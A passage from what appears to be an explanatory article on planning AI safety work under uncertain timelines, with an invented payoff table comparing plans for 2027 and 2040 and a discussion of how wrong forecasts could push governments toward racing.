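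The model also assumes that funding produces research immediately. In practice, donors have to find and train people first, which is a reason to spend sooner. Because the model includes only one decision every ten years, it isn't useful to a donor who thinks AGI may be a year away.

People who are unsure when powerful AI will arrive can also choose safety measures that would work whenever it does. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that it preferred measures it could apply at any time, so that they would be ready if powerful AI came early. Protecting models from theft, which Christiano thinks could take the laboratories up to a year, is useful on nearly every timeline. But people who pick only quick measures may never begin the slow theoretical work that Soares thinks alignment needs.

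### The cost of being wrong

Kokotajlo expects AI research to be fully automated around 2027, and Erdil expects it around 2040. The next table gives invented figures for how many percentage points of risk a large safety programme would remove under each plan.

| Plan | Automation comes in 2027 | Automation comes in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for 2027 and never change | 1 | 1.5 |
| Plan for 2027, then switch in 2028 | 1 | 2.5 |
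| Plan for 2040 | 0.1 | 3 |

Without the option to switch, the programme would do better planning for 2027 only if that date had more than about a 63% chance of being right. Being able to switch in 2028 lowers that threshold to 36%.

Changing plans after a wrong forecast doesn't recover everything. People who planned for advanced AI by 2027 may have spent their savings, skipped training that would have made them more useful in the 2030s, or lost credibility by warning of a disaster that didn't come. If they planned for 2040 and it came much sooner, they would have half-trained researchers and unfinished theories, with no time left to use either. Planning for too early a date usually does less damage to a safety programme, provided that the programme keeps some long projects going.

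For a government, wrongly expecting fast progress can be much more harmful. If it wrongly believes that AI will decide the contest with China by 2027, it may waive safety rules to win a race that was not close to over, and push China to do the same. A government that wrongly expects AI to take until 2040 to become that powerful may have no law in force when it needs one, as the AI Act's slow timetable suggests.

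Governments hear the same forecasts as safety workers, so a warning meant to make people careful may also convince a government that it could soon gain a major advantage from AI. Publishing a forecast together with the conditions under which each country or company would slow down gives the others less reason to assume that it will race.
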